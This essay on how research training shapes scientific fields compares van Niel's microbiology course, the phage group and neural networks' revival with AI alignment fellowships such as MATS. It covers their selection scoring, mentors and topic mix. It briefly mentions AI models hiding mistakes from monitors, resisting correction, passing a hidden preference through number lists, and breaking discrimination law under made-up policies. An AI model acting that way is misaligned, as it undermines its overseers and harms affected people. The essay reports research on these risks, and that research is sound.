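The Dutch microbiologist C. B. van Niel taught the course at Stanford University's marine station in Pacific Grove, California, where he had arrived at the end of 1928. It lasted ten weeks, according to Barker and Hungate's *Cornelis Bernardus van Niel* (1990). The laboratory was so small that he limited the class to eight students at first and later to 14. The course grew from three afternoons a week to three full days, which often ran from eight in the morning until well into the evening.

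Delbrück's students all worked with the same few organisms, while van Niel's learned how to find new ones. They decided what a microbe might live on, provided exactly those conditions and saw what grew in a sample from nature. Purple sulphur bacteria, for instance, grow in a stoppered bottle filled with water, sulphide and bicarbonate and kept in daylight. Van Niel then compared how the different microbes obtained energy and built their cells.

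This comparative approach had led to his own best-known discovery. Green plants use light to turn carbon dioxide into sugar, and give off oxygen. Purple sulphur bacteria also use light to turn carbon dioxide into cell material, but they take in hydrogen sulphide and produce no oxygen. Van Niel proposed one equation for both:

2H₂A + CO₂ → 2A + (CH₂O) + H₂O

For the bacteria, A is sulphur. For plants, A is oxygen and H₂A is water, so the oxygen that plants release must come from water. This would have been much harder to see by studying plants alone. If plant biologists had agreed on one standard plant, their results would have been easier to compare, but they would have had no sulphur bacteria to compare the plant with.

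Van Niel trained students to ask what else a good measurement might mean, a different habit from the demand for better measurements that Delbrück's disbelief encouraged. Van Niel sometimes led students to a plausible but wrong conclusion, knowing that a later experiment would reveal the error. When he explained the history of a subject, he emphasised the other ways people could have interpreted the evidence at each stage.

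He revised his own views too. In 1941 he and his former student Roger Stanier defined bacteria and their closest relatives partly by their lack of sexual reproduction. By 1955 he no longer trusted this definition, partly because biologists had shown that *E. coli* cells exchange genes. In 1962 he and Stanier replaced it with one based on cell structure. These organisms' cells lack the internal membranes that enclose the nucleus in plants and animals.

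People moved between the two circles. Szilard, a graduate of the phage course, had suggested that Lark take either that course or van Niel's. In 1950 only one of van Niel's 13 students came from Stanford, and at least one came from Caltech, where Delbrück worked. Another eleven people, mostly postdoctoral researchers or established scientists, came only for the lectures and discussions. Also, not everyone who took the phage course adhered to its approach. Lark (2015) recalls that Adams paired him there with Joe Bertani, who went on to study lysogeny, which the course had left out.

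Because van Niel's course and the phage group's course taught different tastes, newcomers to biology were less likely to all learn the same blind spots, even if each course made its own students more alike. Van Niel's course could have had that effect on its students, since a charismatic teacher who lectures for hours can produce followers even when he teaches them to consider alternatives. There is no good evidence that his course corrected the phage group's mistakes, since the work that settled the question of lysogeny came from Paris.

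### How neural networks came back

The return of neural networks is a better test of whether short programs can keep a neglected approach alive, because Van Niel's subject was never out of favour. Neural networks fell out of favour after AI's leading centres turned to symbolic methods.

In the summer of 1986 David Touretzky, Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski ran a school on connectionist models, as many people then called neural networks. They held it at Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main centres of symbolic AI. Further schools followed in 1988, 1990 and 1993. Like the phage course, the first school came when its teachers had a new technique that students could use in their own work. The technique was backpropagation, which works out how much each connection in a network contributed to an error so that the network can adjust it. Yann LeCun attended the first school as a French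 doctoral student. He later worked with Hinton in Toronto and then built networks that read handwritten numbers on cheques.

Interest faded again in the 1990s, when other methods were easier to train and often did as well on the small datasets of the time. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started a program on neural computation, with Hinton as its director and LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. It was a lasting network rather than a short program, but it held regular workshops for members and summer schools for students. In 2006 Hinton and others in the program published ways to train networks with many layers by pretraining one layer at a time.

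Most researchers changed their minds after 2012, when Hinton and two of his students won a contest to recognise objects in photographs. Their network's error rate was about 15 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the next-best team. They trained it in less than a week on 1.2 million labelled images, using two graphics processors designed for video games. Nobody could have done this in 1990, because neither the images nor the processors existed.

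This suggests that cheaper computing and more data were the main causes. Backpropagation and the network's basic design dated from the 1980s, and the winning team did not need the program's method of preparing the network one layer at a time. A group in Switzerland, outside the Canadian program, had already won image-recognition contests in 2011 with large networks on graphics processors. If CIFAR had never funded Hinton's group, someone else would probably have made the breakthrough within a few years, but no number of summer schools could have made these networks work well in 1995.

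The programs' most likely contribution was having skilled people ready when the hardware arrived. Like building a TEA laser, training a neural network in those years involved many tricks that people mostly learned from one another. If everyone had left the subject, newcomers in 2010 would have had to rediscover those tricks. It is hard to say how much credit the schools deserve for this. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio were committed to neural networks long before 2004 and would probably have carried on without the Canadian money. The schools may have made more difference to students, who had to decide whether to risk their careers on an unpopular subject.

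A small program can therefore inexpensively sustain work on an approach that most people have abandoned, in case it proves useful. But having such a program doesn't show which approaches deserve support, and for every neglected idea that returns, many probably never do.

### When narrowness is a sound bet

Concentrating on one subject is risky even for someone who has done it successfully. After his work on phage, Delbrück tried the same approach with the fungus *Phycomyces*. According to Hayes, from 1965 Delbrück organised eight workshops at Cold Spring Harbor on the fungus and how it responds to its surroundings. Each lasted about two months, and over twelve years they attracted more than 100 people. The leader, place and format were much the same as before, but *Phycomyces* never became nearly as important to biology as phage.

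The risk was acceptable in both cases because the rest of biology continued as before. A field can safely be narrow when it is small, its experiments are quick and cheap, and a wrong idea soon produces results that do not fit. It also helps if people elsewhere are working on something different, as Lwoff was in Paris. Phage research met all these conditions, and the mistakes its narrowness encouraged probably delayed progress by a few years at most.

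Narrowness is more dangerous when results are slow or ambiguous, because researchers can miss a mistake for decades, as ulcer researchers did. The danger increases if one group trains all the newcomers and decides who gets jobs and money, because there may be nobody left who knows how to do anything else. As a field grows, there is also less reason for it to be narrow. In Kitcher's example, the eighth chemist should already try the second method.

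Most of these arguments depend on a field being able to recover from its mistakes. Doctors could start treating ulcers with antibiotics once they knew the cause, though this was too late for patients who had already had needless surgery. Some mistakes cannot be reversed at all. If a country releases an insect to control a pest and the insect drives other species extinct, later research will not bring them back.

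When mistakes are permanent, the risk depends heavily on whether one group can do the damage alone. In the worked example, five groups each had a 17 per cent chance of being wrong. Deciding separately, they had a 0.01 per cent chance of all being wrong and a 60 per cent chance that at least one was. Separate decisions are therefore very safe if the field loses something only when every group gives up a good method, but reckless if any group can release the insect and each has the same 17 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmless. A field where one group can do permanent damage should keep its research varied and its groups independent, but make them pool their evidence and agree before anyone takes an irreversible step.

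Many alignment researchers think their field is in this position. They fear that an AI system could become capable enough to resist correction before anyone discovers its training has failed. If they are right, alignment can't rely on the kind of late correction that rescued research on lysogeny and neural networks, and it needs people who look for different kinds of failure before such a system exists.

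## How alignment's training programs select and teach researchers

Who enters alignment and what they learn on the way in partly determine whether the field gets people who look for different kinds of failure. Many newcomers take an introductory course, then a technical skills course, and then join a fellowship, where they do research under a mentor. MATS, which runs the best-known fellowship, recommends technical courses such as ARENA and research programs such as SPAR to people who want to improve their chances of getting in.

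These programs mainly cover five areas of research:

- Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal computations to find out how it produces its answers.
- Evaluation researchers test what models can do and how they behave, for instance whether one could help somebody make a biological weapon.
- Oversight researchers look for ways to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Those who work on AI control, a closely related subject, assume that a model may be working against its users and try to limit the harm it could do.
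- Theorists use mathematics and philosophy to study how agents reason and when people would be justified in trusting an artificial one.
- Governance researchers study how laws, companies and international agreements could reduce the risks of AI.

AI companies also run fellowships. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, planned its first one for 10 to 15 people. It reports that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025 and that over 65 per cent have published work from their time there. In one project, fellows gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers unrelated to owls. When they trained a second model of the same type on those lists, it acquired the preference.

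Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, California, runs the Astra Fellowship and works with OpenAI and Anthropic on their own fellowships. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists 45 mentors. The newest program is the MATS Residency, which MATS plans to start in early 2027 for experienced researchers who want to work independently. Some smaller programs, such as PIBBSS and AFFINE, exist mainly to bring in new approaches.

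These were the main programs in December 2026:

| Program | Length | Size | Teachers | What participants do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact | Days to several weeks, mostly online | Thousands since 2022 | Discussion leaders | Introductory courses on AI risk, technical alignment and governance |
| ARENA | About 5 weeks, full-time | About 30 per cohort | Teaching assistants | Coding exercises in interpretability, evaluations and model training |
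| SPAR | About 3 months, part-time and remote | About 300 in one recent round | Mentors from many organisations | Early research projects |
| MATS | 10–12 weeks, often with 6–12 months more | 120 in summer 2026 | 100 mentors | Research projects in seven tracks |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | Over 200 since early 2025 | Anthropic researchers | Experiments on Anthropic's safety priorities |
| Astra | 5 months | 45 listed mentors | Mentors from non-profits, funders and AI companies | Experiments, or research on strategy and governance |
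| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Up to 30 a year | Residents direct their own work | Long projects, new agendas and new organisations |

BlueDot and ARENA teach set material, so everyone in a class learns much the same things. In the fellowships, what people learn depends far more on their mentor, but some employers supply mentors to several programs. Anthropic's researchers, for example, lead a stream at MATS and also teach the company's own fellows.

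Some mentors also control money or jobs. Constellation lists 34 strategy and governance mentors for Astra, 13 of whom work at Coefficient Giving, a large funder of alignment research. Some fellows may therefore later apply for grants from their mentor's employer. More than 35 per cent of Anthropic's past fellows later worked there full-time, so their mentors' influence may well outlast the fellowship.

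### How MATS grew from one mentor to a hundred

In December 2021, *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* (victor-w, 2021) reported that a Stanford group had spent six weeks testing a new program for alignment theorists. Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentored every participant. MATS originally stood for ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars. It now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, and most people admitted to the program have applied to do experiments.

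MATS's summer 2026 cohort was its largest so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors came from AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), the UK government's AI Security Institute, and non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center (ARC). MATS moved to three cohorts a year in 2026. If each were as large as the summer one, it would train 360 people a year, more than half the number it has trained in its history.

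MATS counts 631 alumni, who have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. Three-quarters of those who finished before 2026 work in AI safety or security, and a tenth of alumni have co-founded active AI safety start-ups. These figures are impressive for a five-year-old program, but they include no comparison with similar applicants who were not admitted, so part of the success may be a selection effect.

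Applicants choose from seven tracks: empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building (for people who want to start organisations or programs). The last two tracks were new in autumn 2026. Each track contains several streams, in which one mentor or team works with a few fellows on a shared agenda.

Some streams give fellows more freedom than others. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a cybersecurity stream say they will assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. A biosecurity mentor offers wide latitude and welcomes ideas outside the listed themes. Many other mentors discuss a few possible projects with each fellow. In the Anthropic stream, researchers present projects they want to supervise, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. From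 the second week, each fellow's main mentor is the person who proposed the project. Fellows can also propose projects, but a newcomer with one week to decide will probably choose from what the mentors offer.

Direct teaching takes up little time. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, which could mean as little as 12 of the 480 hours in 12 forty-hour weeks. Some fellows get more, and at ARC, for example, two or three hours a week is not uncommon. Fellows also message their mentors between meetings, but much of their daily feedback has to come from the other fellows, with whom they share offices, meals and housing.

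They also work with research managers, who meet most fellows and mentors every week. The managers help plan projects and deal with obstacles, and they give career advice. Those listed on MATS's staff page include a former diplomat, a marine scientist and a man who spent seven years analysing data for a baseball team. Several entered the field through BlueDot's courses, and some are former MATS fellows. The outsiders among them may question assumptions that a mentor takes for granted, though the mentor usually has more say over the project.

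After the 12-week main program, fellows can apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. Selection depends on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work so far. About three-quarters of fellows continue, according to MATS. They spend roughly 9 to 15 months in the program in total, usually on the same collaboration. For most fellows, MATS is therefore closer to a short apprenticeship than to the three-week phage course, and mentors have more time to pass on their research taste.

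On the MATS home page, Thomas Larsen, a 2022 fellow, recalls that without the program he would have been studying an abstract mathematical theory on his own. He liked maths and had no view about which parts of alignment were important, and he credits the program with giving him one. Marius Hobbhahn, another former fellow, writes that Apollo Research, the evaluation organisation he leads, "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders came to know and trust one another there.

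Hubinger's fellows included Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland, who now runs an organisation that studies how AI systems develop during training. Two of his other fellows, Nina Panickssery and Johannes Treutlein, work at Anthropic, as Hubinger now does. One mentor's fellows can therefore go on to study quite different questions, even if some become his colleagues. But MATS chose these stories to attract applicants, so they don't show what usually happens.

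### What alumni say they gained

MATS surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies (MATS, 2026). When asked what had made the program useful, 32 people named increased skill, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 individual support from staff.

Skill was the single benefit that alumni named most often. The analyst's conclusion that they named it less often than connections and credentials is misleading, because it holds only if résumés, connections and references are counted together, for a total of 75 mentions. Either way, the answers suggest that MATS both teaches people and helps them get jobs, and these effects are hard to separate. A fellow who moves into their mentor's area may have come to think it important, or may just have better contacts there.

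Alumni chose whether to answer, and those who have done well and stayed in touch are more likely to respond. Those who left the field, perhaps because they disagreed with its priorities, are probably underrepresented. The answers are also opinions about the program's effect, and few people can reliably judge what they would have learned elsewhere in the same three months.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 cohort

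Until 2026 each stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central review in the cohort just before. For summer 2026 MATS reviewed everyone centrally before any mentor saw them. According to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, the process went like this:

1. 2,203 people applied and chose their tracks. A language model checked whether they met a minimum standard, and 1,991 passed.
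2. A language model then scored their materials. This was the largest cut, and it left 804 people.
3. The 804 applied to particular streams. Mentors seriously considered 519 of them, usually with a work test or an interview, and ranked 189.
4. MATS offered places to 126 of the 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

That is an acceptance rate of 5.7 per cent, within the 4 to 7 per cent range that MATS gives prospective applicants. The rate was 33 per cent in summer 2022, when MATS first took open applications. Of the 126 people with offers, many of whom had chosen more than one track, 107 had chosen the empirical track and 36 had chosen theory.

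Central review made the second stage very important. A mentor with unusual taste could once pick anyone who applied to the stream, but now chooses mostly from people who have done well on a common set of criteria. For the empirical track, those criteria produced one composite score between 0 and 4:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Half of the technical score was for machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent for software engineering and 20 per cent for maths.

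Before calculating composite scores, MATS reduced the research score of applicants whose experience was far from the work of the streams they wanted. Directly relevant experience counted in full, adjacent experience at 85 per cent and distant experience at 60 per cent. An applicant who scored 3 for everything would get a composite of 3.0 with direct experience but 2.4 with distant experience, just below the average of about 2.5 among empirical applicants who reached the final stage. An applicant with distant experience and perfect marks would get 3.2. The discount could therefore exclude many good applicants with distant experience, though probably not the very best.

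The formula would have suited the phage course badly, since so many of the early phage workers came from physics.

### What the scores predicted

The analysis tests each score mainly by whether it predicted which applicants the mentors would rank. Its measure, AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The results need some care because the written summaries sometimes contradict the tables.

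MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* gives a figure of 82 per cent for the composite among all empirical applicants. This overstates how well the composite predicted mentors' choices, because people with low composites rarely reached the mentors. Among those who did, the figure was 68 per cent. The composite could therefore identify many applicants whom mentors were unlikely to want, but it was a poor guide to which of the rest they would choose.

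MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* reports that the discounts for adjacent and distant experience were close to the best possible for predicting mentors' choices. If mentors prefer people who have already done similar work, a formula that favors such people will predict those choices well, whether or not outsiders would have done good research. The test also included only people who had passed the central stage, so it provides little evidence about people the discount kept out.

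#### The test of research taste

Many empirical streams tested applicants' research taste by asking them to assess a hypothetical research direction involving nanobots. About 390 people took the test, and MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their grades with the mentors' decisions. Mentors ranked 47 per cent of applicants with the top grade, 28 per cent with the second, 21 per cent with the third and 12 per cent with the lowest.

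The test results had almost no correlation with the composite, so the test seems to measure something different. Among the same people, it predicted mentors' choices about as well as the composite (63 per cent against 62). Using both raised this to about 67 per cent, but the sample is too small to be sure the gain is real.

MATS flagged another 24 people for misusing AI tools on the test. Their average score was 64, the same as the average for the top grade, though mentors ranked only three of them. If language models wrote most of those answers, a model could already do about as well on this test of taste as the best applicants. This suggests that the test covers only the part of taste that someone can show in a short written answer, though it can still be useful for people who take it honestly.

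#### Ranking the risks of AI

Applicants also put several AI risks in order of priority and received a score from 0 to 100 for how closely their order matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides applicants into five groups by this score. Mentors ranked 3.8 per cent of the lowest-scoring group and 15.1 per cent of the highest-scoring.

This is the clearest sign that people who share the field's priorities did better, but it does not prove that anyone chose them for that reason. Someone who has read widely about alignment will probably know both the usual view of the risks and how to write a good application. The link was also weaker among finalists. The analyst recommends keeping the question as a quick screen. That screen would reject people who have never thought about the subject, but also people who have thought about it carefully and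 disagree.

#### Later performance

None of these tests shows who does good research. The summer fellows had not started when the analyst wrote, so there were no ratings of their work. The only evidence comes from earlier cohorts, whose applications differed somewhat in content.

MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that application information accounted for 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three of those cohorts. The analyst summarises this as less than 25 per cent, which is wrong for two of the three. But the true figures are probably lower than the calculated ones, because each cohort had only 55 to 67 people with complete data. Chance alone would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in the first cohort, which had 57 people and about five measures, and 14 to 17 per cent in the other two, which had about nine measures.

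MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* shows that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into the program, with an AUC of 70 to 78 per cent, but had no clear relationship with mentors' later ratings. The analyst takes this as a strong reason to drop the test or give it less weight, but the evidence is weaker than that because only people who got in received ratings. Applicants who code badly but get in have usually impressed someone in another way, perhaps with excellent ideas, so they may do as well as the good coders even if coding skill helps both groups. For winter 2027, empirical applicants who reach the technical assessment must still do three to five hours of coding.

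The ratings are also a rough measure. Mentors rated fellows separately on knowledge of the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and "mission alignment", but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* attributes 60 to 69 per cent of the variation to a single overall impression. A mentor who agrees with a fellow about what matters might therefore rate the fellow's experiments more generously, or good experiments might make a mentor think better of a fellow's motives.

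An applicant's publication record was the most consistent predictor across cohorts. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* links it to both mentors' ratings and later publications. Selecting applicants by publication record favours people who have already had a chance to publish.

The analyst calls precise ranking among the top fifth of applicants "largely guesswork". If so, the 63 people on the waiting list probably differ little from the lowest-ranked of the 126 who received offers. MATS could follow both groups for a few years and compare their careers and the subjects they work on. This would cost very little and provide much better evidence than the success of alumni alone, though weaker evidence than a lottery would.

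### Which steps favour people who already agree

Alignment researchers disagree about whether such programs narrow the field. Selection could contribute to narrowing even if the teaching changed nobody's mind.

The score for ranking risks is the only step that directly measures agreement. The discount for distant experience measures familiarity, which often goes with agreement because people who have worked in an area usually think it worthwhile. References may work similarly. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 19.6 per cent of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2 per cent of those without one. Such a referee may be able to vouch for relevant work, but newcomers from other fields are less likely to know one. Constellation's call for applications, *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream*, encourages applicants to include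 a referee from Constellation's network where possible.

Mentors' choices may matter more than any score. Mentors decide which applicants to rank and, later, whether to endorse an extension. Each mentor can reasonably want fellows who are keen on their projects, but if a hundred mentors all choose this way, they may leave out people whose ideas fit no existing stream.

Other parts of the process work against this. MATS does not require experience in AI safety, and how many kinds of AI safety activity an applicant had tried barely predicted mentors' choices (AUC 52.5 per cent). The taste test's questions are about nanobots rather than AI, so an outsider can do well without knowing the field's usual opinions. The final match takes account of applicants' preferences as well as mentors', and MATS confirms that this is still true for winter 2027. On most tracks, applicants who pass the first stage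 now go straight to choosing streams, and only empirical applicants take the standard assessments first.

Streams also differ in the skills they favour. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* covers 34 streams that took empirical applicants. Those in interpretability favoured strong maths and research skills, while those in control and oversight gave more weight to software engineering and soft skills. Streams that evaluate dangerous capabilities had no strong preference for any of the five skills, though soft skills seemed to count slightly against applicants. The groups are small (interpretability mentors ranked only 41 people), so the details could easily be wrong. But if the broad pattern is right, 34 streams choosing separately should produce a more varied cohort than a single committee would.

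MATS let some applicants past the central stage even though their composite scores were too low. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 advanced because of excellent coding scores, and mentors ranked five of them. Another 118 advanced because a language model rated them a good fit for a particular stream, and mentors ranked 13 of those. Without these routes, no mentor in the central process would have considered any of these applicants.

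Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind who has worked with about 60 MATS fellows, runs his own selection process. Of 23 people he was training who also applied through the central process, 14 failed its second stage. Mentors ranked eight of those 14 anyway, although some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own. He and the central reviewers evidently looked for different things, and nobody yet knows who chose the better researchers. Until that is known, a program is safer keeping several selection processes than trying to perfect one.

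## Whether these programs narrow alignment research

Using several selection processes helps only if the research that follows is varied too. Critics argue that it is not, because newcomers end up on problems where quick progress is possible, while the problems that will determine whether advanced AI is safe get little attention. Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, replies that MATS deliberately supports a range of research, but he accepts that its mentors and agendas have shifted from theory towards experiments.

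### The streetlight objection

The objection is named after an old joke about a drunk man who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight, because the light is better there. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, opens *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) with the joke. He had hoped that the field would agree on a paradigm and then progress much faster, but by then he thought that hope was "basically dead", because most researchers were choosing problems by how easy they were to work on.

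A researcher can find out in a month whether a current model hides its mistakes from a monitor. It is much harder to study whether a system far more capable than its makers would keep its aims as it learned to think in new ways, because no such system is available to test. Critics think the success of alignment depends on questions like that, and doubt that results from today's models will apply to such systems.

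These programs can narrow research without anyone being lazy or dishonest. A fellow has about three months and needs something to show employers. At the end of the winter 2023–24 program, over 60 per cent of fellows told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in the field, more than named any other obstacle. That share had fallen during the program, and MATS thought this was because fellows had concentrated on publishable projects instead of repeatedly changing direction. Doing so probably helped their careers, but people working on a field's least understood problems may need to change direction often.

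A MATS mentor who viewed the posters at a later symposium thought a large majority of the projects were fairly shallow, but acknowledged that deep work is hard to finish in three months. The mentor now looks for fellows who would be happy to spend the whole program thinking.

One would-be applicant, who had no doctorate or coding experience, hoped to find a stream with time to think about the nature of intelligence, but got the impression that most mentors wanted help testing very specific hypotheses. This is only one person's view, but mentors have good reason to want that kind of help, since 95 per cent of them said that same winter that taking another fellow would slow down their own projects.

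Funders' preferences can reinforce mentors' agendas. In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 senior people in the field. Those who funded independent researchers said they had plenty of talented applicants, but wanted more proposals within a few promising directions, such as the agendas of MATS mentors, and fewer speculative new ones. MATS takes advice from grantmakers when it chooses mentors, and the number of fellows it can afford depends partly on how much funders like those mentors. Each side may take the other's choices as confirmation of its own.

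Defenders of experimental work reply that the hardest problems are out of reach for now, and that working on easier ones builds the skills and tools to tackle them later. If they are right, the field has only postponed the hardest problems, but newcomers who learn only the experiments may never find out which problems it postponed, or why. Kidd reports that MATS's workshops and reading groups on AI safety strategy have attracted little interest compared with its seminars. In winter 2023–24, one fellow found it much harder to spare half a day for these discussions as deadlines approached, and MATS decided to make them optional. Kidd thinks it is good that fellows now spend more time on experiments. He told a critic of MATS that most of the technical mentors the critic rated highly seemed to think people can learn strategy and research taste on the job.

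Another reply is that researchers cannot tell beforehand which simple experiment will lead to progress on a hard problem. Lwoff's team tried chemical after chemical before finding that ultraviolet light made dormant phages multiply. But Lwoff was already studying the neglected problem when he got lucky, and the critics complain that too few people in alignment are working on the neglected problems there.

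### MATS's defence

MATS has warned that supporting too many mentors with one style of research could unintentionally steer the field. It had 63 fellows in winter 2023–24, when it estimated that the whole field had about 500 technical researchers. It aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some will succeed even if others prove unworkable.

For winter 2024–25, 87 prospective mentors applied to MATS. Together they wanted 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80. Twelve advisors rated the mentors from 1 to 10. MATS generally accepted those who scored 7 or more, and picked some of those between 5 and 7 to make the research more varied, partly to offset any bias among the advisors. Six advisors worked on interpretability and six on control or related testing, but only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how agents reason. MATS gave special attention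 to specialists' ratings in neglected areas, so one person's opinion may have mattered a great deal. The panel's taste matters more now than it once did, because MATS accepted every mentor who applied for summer 2022 but only 27 per cent of those who applied for winter 2026.

MATS tries to keep fellows from simply adopting their mentors' views. In a 2023 reply to critics, MATS said it tells fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentor sees the field without assuming the mentor is right. It invites seminar speakers who disagree with one another. Fellows usually share an office with their own stream, so MATS mixes the streams in housing and discussion groups. By 2023, several fellows had switched mentors when their interests diverged.

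Fellows also have to write a plan that justifies their project. In winter 2023–24, 60 of the 100 marks were for describing the danger and explaining how the research would reduce it. This is a sensible way to discourage fellows from working on something only because it is easy. However, MATS alumni marked the plans, and MATS had designed the plan around the application form of the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for AI safety research. Fellows therefore practised justifying their work in terms that an existing funder would accept. Of the 42 who then applied to the fund, 30 got money.

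Some evidence suggests that fellows learn about views other than their mentor's. Fellows rated themselves out of ten at the start and end of that program, and their ratings for understanding the main organisations' agendas rose by 1.9 points on average, compared with 1.5 for technical skill and 1.35 for research taste. A ten for understanding agendas meant being able to explain any major organisation's agenda well enough to satisfy its own researchers. However, self-ratings are unreliable, and understanding existing agendas may not make someone more likely to start a new one.

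Some fellows have helped start new research agendas. MATS lists seven, including developmental interpretability, which studies how a network's structure forms during training, and gradient routing, which confines a chosen capability to one part of a network. Fellows in summer 2025 and winter 2026 later used gradient routing in their own projects. This is the best evidence that MATS fellows do more than copy their mentors' ideas, although a list of new agendas does not show how many older ones lost researchers.

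Kidd also thinks that the number of fellows with a gift for original concepts has grown as the program has expanded, even though their share seems to have fallen. For example, if a program grew from 60 fellows to 120 and the number with this gift rose from 9 to 12, their share would fall from 15% to 10%. But this is his impression, and counts of what fellows worked on are a better test.

### What fellows worked on

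In winter 2023–24, 52 per cent of MATS fellows' talks featured interpretability. MATS judged this too high and planned to move towards evaluations, oversight and control. It later wrote on its page about the winter 2024–25 cohort that it had made this shift deliberately. The posters listed in MATS (2025) and MATS (2026) show the mix of research topics in two later cohorts.

| Area | Winter 2023–24 (talks) | Winter 2024–25 (fellows) | Summer 2025 (posters) | Winter 2026 (posters) |
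|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 52% | 23% | 15% | 31% |
| Oversight and control | – | 31% | 30% | 24% |
| Evaluations | – | 22% | 20% | 11% |
| Agency | – | 13% | 13% | 11% |
| Governance | – | 10% | 11% | 15% |
| Security | – | – | 11% | 7% |

Interpretability's share fell by more than two-thirds in a year and a half and then doubled. The columns count different things, so small changes mean little. The doubling may also be partly due to a change in how posters were labeled. The winter 2026 interpretability posters included several on whether people can trust a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Most of the summer 2025 posters on that subject were listed under oversight or evaluations.

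Judged by these areas, MATS has not become narrow. Two posters drawn at random from the summer 2025 list would come from the same area about 19 per cent of the time, compared with about 21 per cent for winter 2026. The lowest possible figure with six areas is 17 per cent. The summer 2026 cohort also looks mixed. In the MATS analysis of 34 streams that took empirical applicants, 13 were in control and oversight, 11 in evaluations of dangerous capabilities and eight in interpretability. These counts include one stream twice and leave out Neel Nanda's interpretability stream.

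But different areas can contain very similar projects. In summer 2025, at least six posters, under six different mentors and in three areas, examined whether a model's chain of thought is honest or useful. "Agency", the area closest to theory, covers how ideal agents behave, how they cooperate and how they could learn human values. Its share barely changed, but four of its nine posters that summer were about how language models behave, such as how well they negotiate with weaker models. MATS describes its empirical track, the largest in the program, as defined more by its methods than by any one agenda.

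Critics and defenders can therefore both cite the same figures. MATS covers many subjects, but its fellows increasingly study them by experimenting on language models. These models are becoming alignment's standard material, as strain B and the T phages were for the phage group. Sharing a material makes results easier to compare, but researchers in every area could miss a danger that arises only in a different kind of system.

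MATS's *Summer 2026* shows that the program still includes theoretical work. One stream was about when people can justifiably trust an AI system, and its applicants were judged by their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. The Alignment Research Center offered another stream on the mathematics of explaining what neural networks do.

### Counting the whole field

The mix at MATS would matter less if the rest of the field were doing something different. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) sorts recent research by agenda. Its entries on evaluations include 69 papers, nearly half of them in one agenda, testing models for particular capabilities or tendencies (34 papers). The others are on models' ability to act alone (13), their awareness of themselves and their situation (11), weapons of mass destruction (6) and progress towards human-level AI (5).

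The review also allows a rough test of the streetlight objection, because it matches agendas to a list of problems that one school of thought considers central. Twenty-four agendas address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six address corrigibility, the problem of building a system that will let people correct it or shut it down. Many alignment researchers worry about this problem most. The counts are an imperfect guide, though, because one agenda may have two people working on it and another 50, and an agenda can address a problem without making much progress on it.

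The compilers tried to include early work that is hard to describe, but admit they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems". They also left out most work on policy and misuse. A count like this is likely to overstate the field's focus on publishable research, because it misses people who spend a year thinking and publish nothing.

Counts of people have other problems. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates staff by organisation. Its author told a reader that the fraction of staff working on AI safety at each non-technical organisation was a guess, and may be too high in some cases. The reader objected that the lists included Google DeepMind but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Leaving out large company teams could badly distort an estimate of how many people do experiments.

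Even one program's projects are hard to classify. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026 and tagged one of them, on detecting harmful intentions in AI agents, as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. MATS would have put it in one area. None of these counts is good enough to show whether the training programs are narrower than the field they train people for.

A field can also be narrow because it leaves some researchers out. AI ethics researchers study harms from systems already in use, such as discrimination, and have often disagreed with people who worry about more powerful future systems. In a 2024 talk, *Ryan Kidd on AI safety fieldbuilding*, Kidd said that MATS had no ethicists as such, although some of its researchers worked on aligning AI with human values. He thought it was a mistake that so few ethicists studied advanced AI.

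Safety and ethics research have since come closer in places. One winter 2026 poster tested whether language models that help with hiring obey discrimination law. The models obeyed it under direct pressure, but not when researchers showed them made-up company policies. Another poster found that AI companies and researchers wrote little about environmental harm, the welfare of AI systems and the risks of many AI systems interacting. Fellows can evidently notice what their field leaves out, though these projects do not show that safety and ethics researchers are working together.

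### The rise and fall of sparse autoencoders

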